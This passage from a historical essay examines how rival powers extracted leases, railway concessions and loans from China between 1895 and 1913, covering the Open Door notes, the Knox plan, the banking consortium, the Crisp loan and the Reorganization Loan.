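
Russia's foreign minister, Muravyov, had already proposed to the Tsar that Russia occupy Port Arthur and nearby Dalian. Witte opposed this but lost the argument. In March 1898 Russia demanded a lease of both ports, and Muravyov told the British ambassador that what Germany and Japan had been allowed "could not be denied to Russia". Skřivan and Skřivan doubt that the German landing caused the Russian decision, because Russia had considered taking a port before then. But the landing gave Muravyov an argument and the Chinese government a reason to invite the Russian ships in.

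China's hope depended on Russia and Germany opposing each other in East Asia, but the Kaiser was encouraging Russian expansion there. He had told the Tsar that he would not attack France, or let anyone else disturb the peace in Europe, while Russian troops were busy in the east. Russia was less dangerous to Germany's border while it was occupied with China.

Britain's prime minister, Salisbury, was willing to let Russia lease an ice-free commercial harbor and connect it to the railway, but he objected to a fortified Port Arthur, which he regarded as a standing threat to Beijing. Some of his ministers would have risked war over it, but Salisbury only protested, and China signed the lease on March 27.

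In his memoirs, Witte gave another reason for the signature. He wrote that Li and a colleague, Zhang Yinghuan, received 500,000 and 250,000 roubles respectively, then persuaded the court to accept terms it had just rejected. According to another account, they received 500,000 taels each. When powers bid for a concession, a state can gain from the higher price only if its ministers bargain on its behalf, and here part of the payment went to the ministers.

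### The third loan

While these talks went on, China still needed money for the last payment to Japan. In December 1897 Witte drew up an offer for Russia to arrange £16 million in return for a monopoly on railways, mines and factories in Manchuria, Mongolia and northern China. Russia also wanted a railway to a port of its choice on the Yellow Sea, and a Russian as head of the Maritime Customs when Robert Hart's post became vacant. Witte authorized up to a million roubles in bribes.

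Britain was also negotiating over the loan, and MacDonald repeatedly warned the Chinese that accepting Russia's terms would be dangerous. The Chinese historian Chen Zhengping, whom Fitzpatrick cites, writes that the competing powers even threatened to use force. China rejected the Russian offer, and British and German banks made the loan. They put the bonds on sale in Germany on March 22 and 23, a few days before China leased Port Arthur to Russia.

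Competition does not seem to have made this loan cheap. At the end of 1897, the 1896 bonds traded in Berlin at 96.25 and yielded about 5.3 percent, so the new loan's 5.2 percent was close to what investors already charged China. No government guaranteed the new loan, whereas Russia had guaranteed the loan of 1895.

Russia had wanted a monopoly and a Russian to replace the British inspector-general of customs. China avoided the monopoly, but the British and German banks also asked for control over taxes. Earlier loans had first claim on the customs revenue, so China pledged what was left of it and added several internal taxes on goods and salt, mostly in the Yangtze region. The inspector-general would supervise these internal taxes. If the security proved too small, China had to pledge more taxes and put them under him as well. It also promised to leave the customs administration unchanged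 for the 45-year life of the loan.

The two banks' partnership did not extend to their governments. In January 1897 MacDonald argued that Britain and Germany should work together in China, because "United, England and Germany were strong, disunited powerless". By the end of that year Germany had taken Jiaozhou on its own, and British officials were hearing that Germany supported Russia's plan to replace Hart.

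### How each gain led to the next claim

China's grants soon covered much of its coast.

| Date | Power | What China granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Russia | The railway across Manchuria |
| March 1897 | France | A promise not to transfer the island of Hainan to another power |
| February 1898 | Britain | A similar promise about the Yangtze basin |
| March 1898 | Germany | Jiaozhou Bay for 99 years, with railway and mining rights in Shandong |
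| March 1898 | Russia | Port Arthur and Dalian for 25 years, with a branch railway |
| April 1898 | France | A promise about three southern provinces, and agreement to lease a bay on the south coast |
| April 1898 | Japan | A promise about Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan |
| June and July 1898 | Britain | Land around Hong Kong for 99 years, and the port of Weihaiwei for as long as Russia held Port Arthur |

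Overlach (1919), in *Foreign Financial Control in China*, called these years a time of "conquest by railroad and bank". Railway concessions and loans were the main instruments, and governments promoted their banks to make use of both. China gave up no land by making the promises about provinces, but in his account they mattered because they marked out spheres in which each power claimed to be the only bidder for concessions.

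A concession to one power could also directly harm another. A mission from the Lyon Chamber of Commerce recommended a railway from Sichuan, in western China, to French Indochina. The line would have drawn the trade of four provinces away from Shanghai and Hong Kong, where British merchants were strongest. If China granted the line to France, Britain would therefore have a reason to seek compensation, and China would end up making concessions to both powers.

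In China, powers that lost a bid demanded something else, whereas a bank that loses an ordinary competition for a loan simply drops out. Russia obtained Port Arthur after losing the third loan. When Britain failed to keep Russia out of Port Arthur, it obtained Weihaiwei, across the water. Li could not satisfy one power without giving the others a grievance, which led them to make new demands.

The rivals could also make deals with one another. In January 1898 Witte suggested to the British ambassador that Russia would support British commercial policy if Britain did not oppose Russia in northern China. He said the two powers together could dictate terms in East Asia. Britain refused, but it later agreed on the limits of railway spheres with both Russia and Germany. The American Open Door notes of 1899 and 1900 were partly a response to this division of China.

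### Why China could refuse Italy

In February 1899 Italy asked for a lease on Sanmen Bay, in Zhejiang province south of Shanghai. The Chinese government refused, and in October Italy gave up. The request was much like those China had granted in 1898, and at least as many powers were competing, so rivalry alone cannot explain why China refused this one.

The Chinese government did not regard Italy as a threat. When China and Japan exchanged the ratified peace treaty at the port of Zhifu in May 1895, sixteen foreign warships lay at anchor there, including nine Russian, two German and one Italian. Germany still obtained Jiaozhou Bay, so fleet size cannot fully explain why Italy failed to obtain Sanmen Bay. Germany had landed its forces first and negotiated afterward. China could have recovered Jiaozhou only by fighting or by persuading another power to expel the Germans, and no power was willing.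 At Sanmen Bay, China only had to keep refusing until Italy either used force or gave up.

Italy also had less to offer China and fewer ways to punish a refusal. It was not one of the lenders competing for the indemnity loans, and it had no army on China's border. The Ottoman government made a similar judgment in 1914, when it refused Italy's demand for concessions near Adalia. By 1899 the Chinese had also seen how quickly one lease led to others, which gave them another reason to refuse.

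### Cheap credit against ports and railways

China's clearest financial gain from the rivalry was the £2 million or so that the Russian guarantee saved on the first loan. Its clearest political gain was the return of Liaodong, for which it paid about £4.7 million at the exchange rate that 杨 and colleagues use. Less than two and a half years after agreeing to that payment, China leased the southern end of the peninsula to Russia. Even without counting the railways or other ports, the payment was more than twice the saving on the loan.

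The policy of using foreigners to check foreigners does not deserve all the blame for these losses. Hohenlohe wanted bases before China owed Germany any favor, and Russia had been considering Chinese territory since at least 1895. If Li had asked nobody for help, Japan would probably have kept Liaodong, and the other powers might have demanded compensation for that. Every power also knew that China had lost its northern fleet and badly needed money.

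The Manchurian railway is harder to excuse, because Li granted it while Russia was still relying on persuasion. In return, Russia promised to protect China against Japan, the one power that Russia already had its own reasons to oppose. Skřivan and Skřivan think that Li failed to foresee the other powers' reaction, and that his treaty did much to start the contest for spheres of influence. The treaty also gave China no protection against Russia itself, which by the spring of 1898 had troops in Port Arthur and the right to connect the port to the railway.

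## The Open Door: equal access for the powers, and what it did for China

In 1898, when China granted a port or a railway to one power, others demanded something similar. Privileges in ordinary trade had spread automatically since the 1840s, because China's treaties contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which gives its holder any privilege later granted to another state. In 1899 the United States took up the Open Door, a policy of equal commercial access to China. The policy applied the same principle to the spheres of influence and later to foreign loans.

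### What one power won, all received

Britain obtained the first most-favored-nation clause from China in October 1843, a year after winning the Opium War. *The Genesis of the Open Door Policy in China* (Wood, 1921) quotes the text, which promised British subjects any further privileges that the emperor might grant to other foreigners. The American treaty of 1844, reprinted in Columbia University's *Treaties of Nanjing and Wang-hea* (1997), entitled Americans to "a complete, equal, and impartial participation" in whatever China conceded to anyone else. The same article let China change its tariff only with American consent. France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, Peru and others later made their own treaties. The clauses of the 1840s gave Chinese merchants no rights abroad in return.

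According to Brewminate's *The First Opium War and the Treaty of Wangxia*, the Qing government at first supported the clause as a way to control the foreigners. But the clause made it hard for China to reward one power for helping it against another. Suppose the right to run steamers on a river is worth £100,000 a year to a power that holds it alone but only £40,000 to each of six powers that share it, and each holder costs China £20,000 a year in lost tolls. Without the clause, China could sell the right to one power for up to £100,000 and lose £20,000 in tolls. With the clause, the other five powers would get the same right for nothing, so a buyer would pay at most £40,000 and China would lose £120,000 in tolls. Each power would also rather wait for another to pay.

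This gave Chinese officials a good reason to refuse requests, since they had to grant every concession six times over. But if one power forced a concession from China, the others received it too. In 1858, when Britain and France were at war with China, the United States and Russia obtained similar treaties without joining the fighting. W. A. P. Martin, an American missionary who interpreted for the US negotiators, wrote that the clause let Americans "pick up the fruit when others shook the tree".

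A different wording could have protected China. An Anglo-Chinese convention of 1869 would have required British subjects who wanted a privilege China had granted to another country to accept the same conditions as that country. China could then have asked every power for a payment. The British government never ratified the convention.

The clause worked well for import duties, which can be the same for everyone, but only one power can lease a particular harbor or build a particular railway. The leases of 1898 also put traders from other countries at risk, because a power that ran its own port and railway could charge them more without asking China for any privilege, so the clause would not apply.

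British politicians saw this danger before the Americans acted on it. In March 1898 Lord Curzon told Parliament that opening China to everyone was more likely to preserve it than dividing it into "separate water-tight compartments". Wood credits Britain with the phrase "open door" but traces the idea to the 1843 clause.

### What Hay asked for

In September 1899 the US secretary of state, John Hay, began sending notes to Britain, Germany, Russia, France, Japan and Italy. In the German version, *John Hay to Andrew White, "First 'Open Door' Note, Sept. 6, 1899"*, he asked each power to promise that within its own sphere:

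- it would not interfere with any treaty port or existing foreign interest
- the Chinese tariff would apply to goods of every nationality, except in free ports, and the Chinese government would collect it
- it would charge other countries' ships and goods no more in harbor dues and railway rates than its own.

Hay did not ask any power to give up its sphere, and he left out mining and railway rights, the main reasons for having one. In the note to London, he added that the United States would not commit itself to recognizing exclusive rights, and said he hoped the declarations would help maintain China's integrity. The second request did the most for China because the government would keep its customs revenue from the spheres. China had pledged that revenue to foreign bondholders, so they depended on it too.

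| Power | What it promised | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Equal treatment in Weihaiwei, any future leases and all its spheres | The other powers concerned do the same |
| France | Equal duties, dues and railway rates in its leased territory, with nothing about its sphere | All the interested powers do the same |
| Japan | Assent to the proposal | All the others accept |
| Russia | Equal customs duties on "foreign merchandise" in its leased territory, and no special customs privileges at other ports | The other powers make similar declarations |
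| Italy | Full assent | None |
| Germany | Equal treatment in its Chinese possessions | Other governments do not depart from the principle |

Italy could be generous because it had no sphere of influence. A letter from Lord Salisbury in the Public Record Office shows that Britain had first wanted to omit leased territory altogether. Britain's final wording still left out the land around Hong Kong that it had leased in 1898. Russia's reply did not mention railway rates, although the Russian-controlled railway company in Manchuria could set its own. Wood also points out that Russia could have taxed "foreign merchandise" equally while letting Russian goods in free.

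Britain, France, Japan and Germany had accepted on condition that the other powers did too, so if Russia had not really accepted, they were not bound either. In March 1900 Hay told all six governments that everyone had accepted, that their conditions were therefore met, and that he considered their assent "final and definitive". A government that disagreed would have had to announce that it wanted to discriminate against the others. Hay's message put the powers on record as having accepted, but it did not change what Russia had promised.

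Hay wrote a second note while the Boxers were besieging the foreign legations in Beijing and the powers were sending troops. *The Second Open Door Note (Hay's Circular Letter, July 3, 1900)* described American policy instead of asking for declarations. Hay wrote that the United States sought a solution that would "preserve Chinese territorial and administrative entity" and protect equal trade with "all parts of the Chinese Empire". This aim was much broader than that of the first note, which had dealt only with charges inside the spheres, but no power had to commit itself to it. Porter (1900) reported in *Mr. Porter to Mr. Hay* that the French foreign minister was "thankful for being kept informed".

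### Who would enforce it

Russia occupied Manchuria in 1900 and was slow to leave. In January 1903, in *Mr. Hay to Mr. Conger*, Hay told the American minister in Beijing that he saw no reason to act against new customs stations in Manchuria under Russian commissioners. His only concern was that duties be no higher than in the rest of China. This was consistent with his first note, but it did little to preserve the "administrative entity" mentioned in his second.

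Chinese officials tried to use equal access to counter Russia in Manchuria. Opening more towns there to trade would bring in merchants and consuls from countries that had reason to resist Russian control. Russia demanded that China notify it before opening new ports there and allow no foreign consulates in them. *Mr. Conger to Mr. Hay* reports that the Chinese government refused to discuss these demands.

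The United States was unwilling to fight over Manchuria. The reference work American Foreign Relations notes that Washington showed no interest in 1901 when Japan proposed cooperation against Russia, and that China took less than 1 percent of American exports in 1904. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904, won, and took over Russia's lease of Port Arthur and the southern part of its railway. China recovered neither, and now had two strong powers in Manchuria instead of one.

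### From equal trade to equal shares in loans

China had already tried to borrow from countries that seemed too weak or too distant to threaten it. *United States and the Hukuang Railways* (Xu, 1983) describes how China gave the railway from Beijing to Hankow, on the Yangtze, to a Belgian company, then discovered that French and Russian interests backed the company. In 1898 it chose an American company to finance the line from Hankow south to Canton. A later agreement barred the company from transferring its rights to another nation.

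But anyone could buy the company's shares, and Belgian investors bought control. If they had kept it, French and Russian interests could have dominated a route from northern China to the south coast. The American banker J. P. Morgan later bought back a majority of the shares, but the Americans' sale had shown that a lender chosen for its nationality could come under the control of investors from another country. China canceled the concession in 1905 and paid $6.75 million in compensation, $3.75 million more than the Americans had spent.

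President William Howard Taft wanted American banks back in China. On June 6, 1909, British, French and German banks initialed a loan agreement with China for the Hukuang railways, which included the Hankow–Canton line and another from Hankow toward Sichuan. The United States demanded a share of the loan. Henry Fletcher, the American chargé in Beijing, cited a 1904 assurance that China would notify American and British investors if it needed foreign money for the Sichuan line. The US government read this as a right to preference.

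China then stopped the loan. Fletcher (1909), in *Chargé Fletcher to the Secretary of State*, reported that a foreign ministry official named Liang had told the European banks that China would not conclude it until they settled with the Americans. Liang hoped the Americans would accept an equal share of the lending without also insisting on supplying materials. But Taft's secretary of state, Knox (1909), in *The Secretary of State to Chargé Fletcher*, wanted "absolutely equal rights in every particular".

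That summer Taft appealed directly to China's regent. In *The President of the United States to Prince Chun*, he professed an "intense personal interest" in using American capital to promote China's welfare without endangering its independence. But the American proposal would have put China further into debt to reduce the European groups' loss. Fletcher suggested raising the loan by about 12.5 percent to make room for an equal American share. If four groups had divided the larger loan equally, each European group's share would have fallen from 33 percent of the original amount to 28 percent. Without the increase, it would have fallen to 25 percent.

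The governments agreed on their shares in Paris in May 1910, after a dispute among themselves that had caused much of the previous year's delay. Ambassador Reid reported from London that they would ask China to complete the agreement "without delay". In July the four legations presented identical notes, which are enclosed in Calhoun (1910), *Minister Calhoun to the Secretary of State*.

An American bank that offered a cheaper loan would have given China an alternative to the Europeans' loan. Asking for a quarter of that loan instead added a creditor and removed a possible competitor. China may still have gained some protection, since the Americans would have a reason to object if the Europeans used the loan to seize control of the railways.

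Xu argues that American entry prolonged the negotiations, intensified the rivalry among the powers and contributed directly to the revolution of 1911. The records support the claim about the negotiations well. The link to the revolution is harder to establish, because people in the provinces had already opposed foreign control of railways when the Belgians bought the Hankow–Canton company, and they would probably also have resisted a loan from three countries without the United States.

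### The Knox plan brings Russia and Japan together

Knox tried to apply the Open Door to Manchuria's railways as well. American and British interests had agreed with China on a new line from Chinchow, near the coast, to Aigun on the Russian border, which would compete with the Russian and Japanese railways. In November 1909 Knox proposed something much larger to Britain in a memorandum, *The Secretary of State to Ambassador Reid* (Office of the Historian, 1909).

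China would own all of Manchuria's railways, buying them with money lent by the interested powers. Until it repaid the loan, people from those countries would supervise the whole system, and firms from those countries would have preference in supplying it. If this proved impossible, Britain and the United States would support the Chinchow–Aigun line, invite friendly powers to join, and lend China money to buy any existing lines that their owners offered to sell.

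Under Knox's plan, China would have recovered legal ownership of the railways, and no single power could have used them to control the region. But China would also have owed money to a group of governments that ran its railways together. Knox said the plan would avoid the "irritations" caused by bankers' "uncontrolled direct negotiations" with the Chinese government, but those negotiations also gave China a chance to compare offers.

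Knox expected Russia and Japan to welcome the chance to share the costs of their railways. The American chargé, Schuyler, delivered a version of his proposal to the Russian foreign minister, Izvolsky, which argued that the two countries could shift much of the burden of running and protecting the railways onto the other powers. Knox misjudged what they valued, because each would have given up control of its own railway for a share in supervising everyone's, and both used their railways to move troops as well as goods.

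On January 14, 1910, Izvolsky told the British ambassador that Russia and Japan had discussed the plan confidentially and that Russia would refuse the larger scheme (Nicolson, 1910, *Sir A. Nicolson to Sir Edward Grey*). A week later both governments turned it down. Russia said that nothing threatened China's sovereignty and that the plan would harm interests it had built up through "colossal efforts and sacrifices" (cable in Papers Past, *Manchurian Railways*). Britain did not support Knox against them because it was Japan's ally and wanted good relations with Russia.

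Russia also obstructed the smaller project. In February it had heard that China's regent had approved the Chinchow–Aigun contract. Russia claimed in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum from the Russian Embassy* (1910) that the United States had invited it to take part and so had to consult it before going further. The United States had meant the invitation to make the project acceptable, but Russia used it to argue for delay.

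In July 1910 Russia and Japan signed a convention promising to maintain the existing situation in Manchuria and consult each other if anyone threatened it. In a secret part they confirmed the division between a Russian north and a Japanese south that they had agreed in 1907. Knox gave the two recent enemies a common reason to strengthen this existing understanding. China had favored American investment as a counterweight to both of them, but they cooperated to keep that investment out instead of competing for China's favor.

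### Why the powers did not partition China

Newspapers in the United States and China celebrated Hay as the man who had saved the Chinese Empire. Some facts fit this view. The powers did not divide China after defeating the Boxers, and Chinese officials and foreign diplomats could cite the pledges when a power wanted exclusive rights. In January 1915 Japan presented the Twenty-One Demands, which would have made China nearly a Japanese protectorate. Japan dropped the most extreme demands when the United States and Britain objected, which suggests that diplomatic pressure could have some effect. But it kept most of its economic demands, and China accepted them under threat of force.

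Another explanation is that the powers feared one another and did not want the cost of governing China. An Anglo-German agreement of October 1900 reflects their fear of one another. Both governments endorsed open trade and disclaimed territorial ambitions, but if another power took territory, they would discuss how to protect "their own interests", according to the text in the Directory and Chronicle's *The United Kingdom and Germany Relative to China* (1913). They did not promise to defend China, and each remained free to seek compensation.

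Occupying China would also have required many troops. The powers sent about 20,000 in 1900 just to relieve the legations. Chinese officials collected the taxes for the Boxer indemnity without the powers having to use their armies. An intact Chinese government was more useful for collecting that money than a divided country occupied by several foreign armies.

The timing favors this second explanation. The Open Door pledges remained in force, but the pressure on China varied with the ability of the other powers to resist. Russia moved into Manchuria when it had a large army nearby and no other power was willing to force it out. Japan fought Russia there in 1904, then shared the region with it. Japan made its demands of 1915 while the European powers were occupied with a world war. The pledges may have made some demands more embarrassing to make, but they do not explain these changes in pressure.

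Wood, who headed the Chinese Political Science Association, called the Open Door "little more than a diplomatic fiction" and observed that the powers repeatedly reaffirmed it because they kept violating it. He quotes an interpretation attributed to the Russian statesman Witte, under which a power could acquire rights in one part of China as long as others could obtain similar rights elsewhere. On this reading, the powers could have divided the whole country and still treated one another equally. A history of the policy in the Oregon Digital archive likewise concludes that the 1899 notes concerned equality among foreigners, not between foreigners and Chinese.

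This criticism is right about the rules, since Hay did not ask China to help set them. It goes too far if it means the rules were worthless to China, which had an interest in collecting its own customs duties in foreign spheres. The policy helped China most when equal access prevented one power from shutting out the rest, and least in borrowing, where it meant that the banks shared a loan instead of competing for it.

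### The Nine-Power Treaty

In February 1922, at a conference in Washington, nine countries finally put the Open Door into a single treaty: the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and China. The official British text, the FCDO's *Treaty between the United States of America, Belgium, the British Empire, China* (1925), lists safeguarding "the rights and interests of China" among the treaty's aims. The eight foreign powers agreed to respect China's independence and territory, and not to seek monopolies or new spheres of influence there. Capistrano explains that Japanese historians usually treat the treaty as part of a "Washington system" in which cooperation among Britain, the United States and Japan replaced the older alliances and spheres.

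China was now a party to the treaty, and the powers had promised to respect its territory as well as one another's trade. However, the treaty required them only to consult if someone broke it. The Soviet Union, which still had an interest in the northern Manchurian railway, was not a party.

In September 1931 Japanese officers in Manchuria blew up a section of their own railway, blamed Chinese soldiers and used the explosion as an excuse to seize the region. China appealed to the League of Nations, and the United States announced that it would not recognize changes made in violation of the treaty. None of the other signatories was willing to fight Japan or cut off its trade. In March 1932 Japan set up a state called Manchukuo, whose founders promised to respect the Open Door, and made the last Qing emperor, Puyi, its nominal head.

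## The creditors' cartel: the China Consortium of 1909 to 1913

In 1909, thirteen years before the Nine-Power Treaty, the banks that lent to China made their own agreement on equal treatment because a Chinese official had just played them off against one another.

### Zhang Zhidong gets a better offer

Zhang Zhidong had governed Hubei and Hunan, on the middle Yangtze, for most of two decades. By 1909 he was one of the dynasty's chief ministers and ran the Hukuang railway project. When China bought back the Hankow–Canton concession from its American owners in 1905, Britain lent £1.1 million toward the price. Grey, the foreign secretary, later admitted in Hansard's *Chinese Railways British Loans* that Britain had made the loan to gain control of the railway.

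In 1905 Zhang had promised Britain in writing that if China needed foreign money to build the line, it would borrow from British lenders "at equally favorable terms", in Fletcher's paraphrase. This gave the British a right to match a rival's offer, but they acted as if it guaranteed them the loan.

In March 1909 Zhang signed a preliminary agreement with the agent of a German group. The agreement followed the "Pukow terms", named after a 1908 railway loan that had left construction and spending largely to Chinese officials. Grey told Parliament that the Chinese considered the German terms better than anything the British group would offer or "the British Government could have approved".

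A telegram by Grey (1909), in *China Railways*, describes a meeting on March 12 at which representatives of the agent's German employers said he had signed under a misunderstanding. They wanted to cancel the terms and hoped the British and French ministers in Beijing would help. At the same meeting, a British railway company presented a draft agreement under which British, French and German syndicates would issue all Chinese railway loans on equal terms, insist on a minimum level of control over the money, and take turns nominating the chief engineer. The Germans accepted most of it and asked to extend it to every kind of loan.

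The truce was shaky at first. On March 31 Grey passed on a report that the Germans had made a firm offer for a second line on the same easy terms. A few days later the Foreign Office (1909) protested to China that it had broken the "spirit" of Zhang's promise. Britain presumably appealed to the spirit because it had not matched the German terms and so could not easily rely on the promise's wording.

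The banks settled by changing which railway lines each would finance. The Germans moved from the Hankow–Canton line to the Sichuan line, and French lenders joined the British on the Hankow–Canton line. This agreement led to the Hukuang loan of £5.5 million in June 1909. Grey said the purpose of the compromise was "to secure more control and avoid competition".

Fletcher, the American chargé, thought the banks' arrangements had made it almost impossible for China to borrow for railways outside the old concessions, closing "the open financial market" to it. He also called the restriction a healthy check on a government that might otherwise borrow its way to bankruptcy. Zhang, who had shown that German and British bankers could be made to compete, died that autumn. The banks had also learned from the episode and could still act on it.

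### From three groups to six

The American group that Taft had pushed into the Hukuang loan joined the consortium in 1910, bringing it to four groups. In April 1911 the four groups agreed to lend China money to reform its currency. According to Fitzpatrick, Article XVI of the contract gave them first preference on future loans and on foreign investment in the Manchurian projects that the loan would support.

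Such a preference can discourage other lenders even if the favored banks must match the best price. An outside bank has to spend months preparing an offer, and it wins only if four of the world's best-informed lenders decide its terms are too generous to match.

Russia and Japan objected to Article XVI because they claimed northern and southern Manchuria, respectively, as spheres of influence. Russia demanded either open competition or a place in the consortium. Neither country had much capital to export, and both borrowed abroad. Franz Urbig, who chaired the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank, warned that their banks would bring their governments' territorial aims into the consortium. Charles Addis of HSBC sympathized with Urbig but saw no way to overcome the two countries' objections except to admit their banks.

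The governments admitted Russia and Japan for diplomatic reasons. *British Policy in the Reorganization Loan to China 1912–13* (Chan, 1971) cites documents showing that Britain accepted Russia because France supported it, and Japan because of the Anglo-Japanese alliance. The governments also hoped that the two expansionist powers would cause less trouble inside the group than outside it. In March 1912 the four groups agreed to expand to six. Grey told Parliament that each group was entitled to an equal share of any loan (Hansard, 1912), so Russia and Japan could together claim a third.

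Russia and Japan could also obstruct the consortium's lending. In June 1912 they said they would leave if China used the money for purposes they opposed on strategic grounds. Russia had already made its participation conditional on recognition of its primacy in northern Manchuria, Mongolia and Turkestan. The consortium's members would not compete to lend to China, and these two gained more from a weak China than from a solvent one. Chinese officials concluded that Russia and Japan had joined to keep China from getting any money at all.

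### How governments kept other lenders out

A revolution began in October 1911, and the last Qing emperor abdicated the following February. Yuan Shikai, the general who had negotiated the abdication, became provisional president of a republic with almost no cash. On March 2, 1912, according to the State Department's *The American Minister to the Secretary of State*, Yuan's government in Beijing needed 1,185,000 taels immediately and had 170,000.

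The four groups advanced the difference in return for two options, one covering the government's monthly needs until the summer and the other a large "reorganization loan", which the Chinese expected to reach £60 million over five years. Yuan's letter granted the second option on condition that the groups' terms were "equally advantageous with those otherwise obtainable". Zhang had made a similar promise in 1905.

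Within days the groups also asked that China negotiate with nobody else until the reorganization loan was complete. Their own agents in Beijing pointed out that this could bind China for five years and would amount to a monopoly, which the groups could secure only with their governments' support.

On March 14 Yuan signed an agreement with an Anglo-Belgian syndicate for a one-year advance of £1 million. For each £100 of bonds, the syndicate paid £97 and would receive £105 a year later, a cost of about 8.2 percent. The four groups were offering £95.50, less £1 in charges, for nine-month bills, which came to about 7.8 percent a year if China repaid £100. Yuan took the slightly more expensive loan, probably because it was larger and came without supervision of his spending.

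The ministers of the four powers protested together. They had a fair case, since the option on monthly needs contained no promise about matching terms. But the banks and governments also wanted to prevent competition. On the day Yuan signed, the Foreign Office (1912) told the chairman of the Eastern Bank, a British member of the rival syndicate, that governments had to prevent a return to the "former dangerous policy of unprofitable international competition in China". That policy, it said, had let China borrow without adequate guarantees and had stopped governments from controlling the terms.

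The Eastern Bank complained of unfair treatment. It had told the Foreign Office about its plans in January and had been promised proper assistance in February. The Foreign Office replied that it had not yet pledged itself to the four groups at that time. Addis had since asked for exclusive support, and officials had agreed after some hesitation about favoring one British bank over the rest.

British banks needed their government's help to collect bad debts in China, so losing that help was a serious penalty. The penalty also helped hold the cartel together, since six equal lenders have more reason to break up than three. In January 1913 the British noticed that a Belgian company had signed a £10 million railway contract with China the previous September. Belgium could probably not supply all the money. In a memorandum printed by the State Department, Britain argued that it would be unfair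 for one of the six powers to profit "by the abstention of the rest", and proposed that all six refuse to support any of their nationals who financed the line. Britain expected this to force the contract to be cancelled, after which the six groups could take over the business and pay compensation.

### The Crisp loan

In the summer of 1912 China found a lender who cared less about official support, the London stockbroker Charles Birch Crisp. His agent signed a preliminary agreement in Beijing on July 12. Crisp told the press that he had entered the business because Grey had secretly given one British bank a monopoly, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *China's Loan* (1912). On August 30 he concluded a loan of £10 million.

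Jordan and Grey (1912) recorded the terms in telegrams between Beijing and London. The loan was priced at 95, with 5 percent interest and a term of forty years. China pledged what remained of its salt revenue and a tax on property transfers, but did not have to let foreigners check its spending. Jordan, the British minister in Beijing, thought the scheme unworkable because the salt revenue could not cover even the Boxer indemnity, which already had a claim on it.

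Crisp could offer easier terms than the six groups because, like the banks, he left most of the risk of default to investors, but unlike him, HSBC and the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank had sold Chinese bonds for years and had a reputation to protect. He also had no government behind him that wanted something from China. But his claims were not always reliable. On his first visit to the Foreign Office he gave the impression that he represented a syndicate of three banks, including Lloyds, which Grey later said "did not correspond with the facts" (Hansard 1912).

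At a meeting on September 10, Crisp told Gregory, an official in the Foreign Office's Far Eastern Department, that he did not see how the government could stop him. Gregory answered that Britain could not put pressure on the syndicate but could put "considerable pressure on the Chinese Government" and would do so at once (Grey 1912). Crisp agreed to postpone the issue and to take no further step without notice. Thirteen days later his representative gave notice that the prospectus was about to appear, which suggests that Crisp had used the time to line up underwriters, the firms that promised to buy any bonds the public did not want.

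British officials could withhold favors from a British bank that hoped for future business, but they had little leverage over a broker with willing buyers. It was easier to threaten China, the borrower. Jordan asked China to disavow the agents who had signed the loan agreement on its behalf, and his legation refused even to receive a copy. A member of Parliament suspected that the refusal was meant to prevent a market quotation. Grey replied that it only showed that Britain took no responsibility for the loan (Hansard, 1912).

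Grey also held that China was not free to borrow elsewhere while negotiating with the six groups. China had reportedly told them in July, and again in August, that the talks were over, though it weakened its case by asking them for more advances as late as September 21. But if Yuan's letter of March still applied, China had promised the large loan only to banks that matched the best terms available, and the six groups had not matched Crisp's.

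Crisp put half of the loan on sale on September 26 and 27. Some underwriters grew nervous when they heard about Jordan's opposition. The Gisborne Times' *China's Loan Problem* (1912) reported that Crisp offered to release them and pay them half a percent in compensation, but that nearly all stayed in. The Spectator (1912) argued that both sides had behaved properly, since the Foreign Office's pledges to other powers obliged it to obstruct the loan and Crisp was entitled to run the financial risk.

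The sale proved that London investors would lend to China without foreign control of its spending, but the loan was too small for China's needs. That same week Jordan gave Yuan a list of debts totaling nearly £10 million due over the next nine months, including £5.5 million for the Boxer indemnity. According to The Spectator, even the whole Crisp loan would barely have covered them. British officials discussed demanding all of China's overdue payments at once, and the Boxer powers jointly protested the pledge of salt revenue. Yuan complained that a ban on outside loans would ruin China.

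By November China was talking to the six groups again. It later paid Crisp £150,000 to give up the second half of his loan. The banks then tried to stop anyone from repeating his success. Their draft of December 1912 barred China from issuing any other government loan for six months without their consent.

### The Reorganization Loan

The new draft was for a loan of £25 million. On February 3, 1913, correspondents in Beijing expected China to sign it the next day, at 5.5 percent interest, according to the New York Times' *Big Chinese Loan Settled* (1913). Instead, the powers quarreled for almost three months over which of them would supply the foreign officials who were to oversee the money.

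The first choices had been a Dane for the salt tax, an Italian for the audit office and a German for the office of national loans. France objected to officials from countries outside the consortium, Russia wanted a post, and Britain insisted on the salt tax, so Germany asked for a second post as compensation. Relations became so bad that HSBC considered making the loan with the German bank alone. Rivalry within the consortium delayed the loan without lowering its price for China, which needed the money and was falling further behind on its indemnity payments.

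The United States left during this quarrel. Woodrow Wilson had become president on March 4 and refused to ask the American banks to take part. In *A Statement on the Pending Chinese Loan*, he said the conditions seemed to "touch very nearly the administrative independence of China itself" and might one day involve the United States in forcible interference there. The State Department's *The American Chargé d'Affaires to the Secretary of State* reports that the chargé in Beijing told his colleagues he would take no further part in the talks. The American banks withdrew too, because they would not lend without their government's support.

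German and Japanese officials suspected that Wilson was preparing to compete with them. Their suspicion may have had some basis, since Chan found signs in the British files that Americans later proposed loans of $25 million and $125 million. The five remaining groups signed with China on April 26, about five weeks after Wilson's statement. Fear of an American offer may have hurried them, though China's arrears and political situation were also pressing.

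Investors paid £90 for each £100 of 5 percent bonds, and the banks kept £6 of this as commission. China therefore received £21 million and owed £25 million, which it was to repay over 47 years. About half of the cash went to pay off advances, overdue indemnity payments and other old debts. The table compares the loan's price with that of Crisp's loan, assuming that China repaid each in equal yearly amounts.

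| | Crisp loan, 1912 | Reorganization Loan, 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | £10 million agreed, £5 million issued | £25 million |
| Interest rate | 5% | 5% |
| Years to repay | 40 | 47 |
| Price (% of face value) | 95 | 90 |
| Yield at that price | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| Foreign control of spending | None | Foreign officials in the salt, audit and loan offices |

The five-point difference in price was worth £1.25 million on a loan of £25 million. The cartel was probably not responsible for all of it. The First Balkan War, which began in October 1912, had made borrowing more expensive across Europe, and a £25 million loan is harder to sell than a £5 million one. Still, investors did not pay more for the later bonds, even though foreign supervision should have made them safer.

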